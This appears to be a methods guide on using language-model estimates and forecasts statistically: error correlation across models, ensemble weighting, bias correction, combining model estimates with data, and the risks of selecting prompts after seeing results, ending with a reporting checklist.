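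Choosing models from different developers does little to keep them from accepting the same false claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes on 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of this overlap would occur by chance even if the errors were independent. For example, two judges that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them, so judges need to be more accurate as well as more diverse.

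Measuring *r* normally requires known values, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without them that two models share some errors. In the town example, a researcher could ask two models whether town A is larger than town B and, in a separate conversation, whether B is larger than A. A model that answers yes both times must be wrong once, so if both models do this, they share an error. The method gives only a minimum, because it misses the errors two models share when both consistently reverse the true order. In the worst case in the study, 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, while contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were.

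Models' forecasting errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. If two models drew their forecasts independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and concludes that they act as "a single oracle with noise". The 0.77 is the right number for predicting how much averaging the forecasts would reduce the squared error, but it isn't evidence that the models share misconceptions.

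### When an ensemble beats its best member

For squared error, an average is never worse than its typical member. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that holds for any forecasts *p*ᵢ and outcome *y*:

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The error of the average forecast equals the average error of the individual forecasts minus their spread. More spread helps only if the individual errors don't grow with it. Adding random numbers to the forecasts would increase both the spread and the individual errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than mere spread.

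The identity doesn't show whether the average beats the best member. Suppose one model has a standard error of 0.3 and another 0.4. Their plain average beats the better model only if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is below about 0.46. If *r* is 0.6, the average has a standard error of 0.31, slightly worse than the better model alone. The best weighting gives the weaker model 17% and has a standard error of 0.295, hardly an improvement. In general, the weaker model should get positive weight only if *r* is less than the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger, here 0.75.

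This helps explain why studies of ensembles reach opposite conclusions. Plain votes often do worse than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, and the best model got 90.5%. Models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure means little, since 15 models guessing blindly among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, but the paper takes it as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which reports a tournament in predicting the success of new ventures, every combination tried did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, including one that added the best human.

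However, the best model is easier to identify after a test than before it. Of the nine models Kohli used as judges, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on one set of sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Comparing an ensemble with whichever model did best in the same results favors the single model.

Choosing an ensemble's members or weights using separate data improves its results. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from 70 model configurations in 16 groups, using weights learned from earlier questions. In 11 of the groups, some pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. Each group had about 70 such pairs on average, so a user would still need a way to pick a good pair in advance. Adding more models did not reliably improve the results.

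Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two made similar forecasts. The best combination's score is probably too high, since they used the same 113 questions to select and test it.

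Good ensembles now forecast about as well as human experts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares automated forecasters with ten professionals on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A team of the top ten bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, down from a gap of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Chance could easily produce a gap as small as 0.26. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, so adding the other bots made the result much worse.

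The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and the leading system combined several models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the models have kept improving. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because people and bots forecast in the same season.

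### Correcting bias and compression

If a model's estimates are consistently too high, or too close together, a line fitted to the validation set can correct them:

$$\log x = \alpha + \beta \log y$$

Here *y* is the model's estimate and *x* is the true value. The line predicts true values from estimates because, in practice, we want to know what population to expect when the model's estimate is 8,000.

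In an invented example, the typical estimate for the validation towns is about 4,000, and their typical true population is about 3,200. The correction for other towns depends on the slope *β*.

| Model's estimate | Corrected, slope 1.4 | Corrected, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 4,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 8,000 | 8,400 | 4,500 |

A slope above 1 spreads out estimates that were too close together, while a slope below 1 pulls together estimates whose differences were partly noise or invention. If the slope is zero, every town gets the same figure, whatever the model answered.

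How much correction is safe depends on the number of known cases. If the estimates and the errors around the line both have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin for the slope is about ±0.77 with 10 cases, ±0.38 with 30 and ±0.20 with 100. With only 10, it is better to leave the slope at 1 and correct only the typical ratio of estimate to truth. Changing the model, the wordings or the way of averaging requires fitting a new line, and the corrected errors need checking on cases that weren't used to fit it.

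Outside the range of the validation set, the line can make an estimate much worse. With the slope of 1.4, an estimate of 100,000, which may have been accurate, becomes 288,000. Given the margin of error from 30 cases, it could become anything from 85,000 to 980,000. This range also assumes that the line stays straight, which it probably doesn't, because models' estimates tend to be more accurate for cities than for small towns.

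A corrected logarithm also gives a typical value, not an average. If the errors around the line follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average population is 27% higher than the typical one. Someone adding up many towns to get a regional total should therefore multiply by 1.27, but this factor doesn't apply when estimating the typical size of one town.

Forecast probabilities can be corrected similarly with Platt scaling, which fits the line to the logarithm of the odds. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging ten forecasts was much more accurate than using one, and that Platt scaling then made the average as accurate as superforecasters' forecasts. Platt scaling can help partly because averages tend to be too cautious. If two forecasters start from 50% and each moves to 70% on separate evidence, the combined evidence justifies about 84%, but the average stays at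 70%. If they relied on the same evidence, 70% is right. How far to move the average away from 50% therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and can be estimated from past outcomes.

### Combining an estimate with measurements

Often there are a few real measurements too. Suppose a model estimates that an average is 100, with a standard error of 20, and five observations have a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 40. A standard error of 20 makes the model's estimate worth 40²/20², or four observations. The combined estimate is the weighted average

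$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 5 \times 130}{4 + 5} \approx 116.7$$

If the model's real error is 40, its estimate is worth only one observation, and the answer should be

$$\frac{1 \times 100 + 5 \times 130}{1 + 5} = 125$$

An estimate worth five observations, the rough average in *OPENESTIMATE*, would give 115.

Overconfidence does more harm than you would expect from the gap between 116.7 and 125. The table compares three choices when the model's real standard error is 40.

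| Method | Answer | Real standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the model | 130 | 17.9 |
| Combine, using the correct error of 40 | 125 | 16.3 |
| Combine, believing the stated error of 20 | 116.7 | 20.4 |

Used properly, the model gives a slightly better estimate than the data alone. If the user believes the model's stated error, the resulting estimate is worse than one that ignores the model. That estimate also has a claimed standard error of 13.3, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only 80% of the time.

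There is a simple limit to how much overconfidence the combination can tolerate. Let *s* be the model's stated standard error, *t* its real one, and *v* the variance of the data's mean. The combination beats the data alone only if

$$t^2 < 2s^2 + v$$

Here *v* is 40²/5, or 320, so *t* must be below 33.5, about 1.7 times the stated error. Some current models probably meet this limit and others don't. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% ranges contained the true answer for 79% of news questions, and Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges contained it for 43% of survey questions. If errors follow a bell curve, these results imply errors about 1.3 times as large as stated for Gemini and 3.5 times for Claude.

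The weight is therefore safest when based on the errors that remain on a validation set after correction, rather than on the model's stated range. The model should also give its estimate before it receives the five observations. Otherwise, the estimate may already include them, and the formula would count them twice.

### Choosing the prompt after seeing the results

Anyone who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting result can produce a finding from noise. Messing calculates the expected gain from reporting the highest of *K* equally good configurations by multiplying the pipeline's standard deviation by the average maximum of *K* draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws, that average is 1.54. In the earlier town example, the wording's effect on all towns had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log10 units. Reporting the highest of ten reasonable wordings would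 therefore raise the typical population estimate by an expected 0.154 log10 units, or 43%.

Developers can raise benchmark scores in the same way. Messing cites a case in which 27 private versions of Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before launch and only the best score became public. In a simulation with one judge and one prompt, picking the best of 27 equally good entries added 56 points to the rating, enough to change the order of neighbouring models. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the gain to 32 points.

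Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem in social science. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing. Each task had five to seven prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contained more right-wing sentences than another's, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

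For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one showed a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. These figures include some very small models, but even with only the seven best, a determined researcher could produce a false difference 69.7% of the time and hide a real one 68.1% of the time.

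It took few attempts because the model labels were often misleading even without selection. A single configuration found a false difference 26% to 33% of the time, depending on the model, instead of the 5% that the significance test allows. Ten independent tries, each with a 28% chance of a false finding, would produce at least one 96% of the time. Baumann and colleagues put the risk of a wrong conclusion at about 31% for the best models, averaging the rate of false findings with the rate at which real differences were missed or reversed.

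Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. The study treated the human labels as the truth and a significance level of 0.05 as a sharp cutoff, so a p-value that moved from just above 0.05 to just below it counted as a false finding. Error rates were highest near the cutoff, but they remained substantial far from it. The models are also old now. None of the tasks asked for a numerical estimate, but the arithmetic of selection applies to estimates too.

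Analyses that used only 100 human labels produced false findings in about 10% of cases. Adding many model labels without correcting for their errors raised that rate to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections brought the rate down to the intended level, but they could increase the share of real differences that analyses missed by up to 60 percentage points.

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. Choosing a prompt for its accuracy on known cases is legitimate, but the selection inflates its score on those cases. A fair estimate of its accuracy requires cases that weren't used to choose it.

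### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the estimate and to see what else the researcher could have reported. The entries below are for an invented study of market towns.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity and cases | Residents within the town boundary at the last census, for 100 towns drawn at random from an official list |
| Wordings | All ten in full, with who wrote them and how they were checked |
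| Repeats | Five per wording, each in a new conversation, at temperature 1 |
| Models and dates | Exact version names, settings and the days of the calls |
| Missing answers | Refusals and unreadable replies for each model, and how the analysis treated them |
| Spread by source | Variances in log10 units: towns 0.30, wording 0.01, town × wording 0.06, repeats 0.05 |
| Averaging | Median of the repeats, then the mean of the logarithms over wordings |
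| Validation | Number of known towns, how they were chosen, correlation with its interval, typical ratio of estimate to truth, and the error of a simple rule |
| Correction | The fitted line, the range of estimates it covers, and its errors on towns held back from the fit |
| Other attempts | Every model and wording tried, including pilots, with the result from each |
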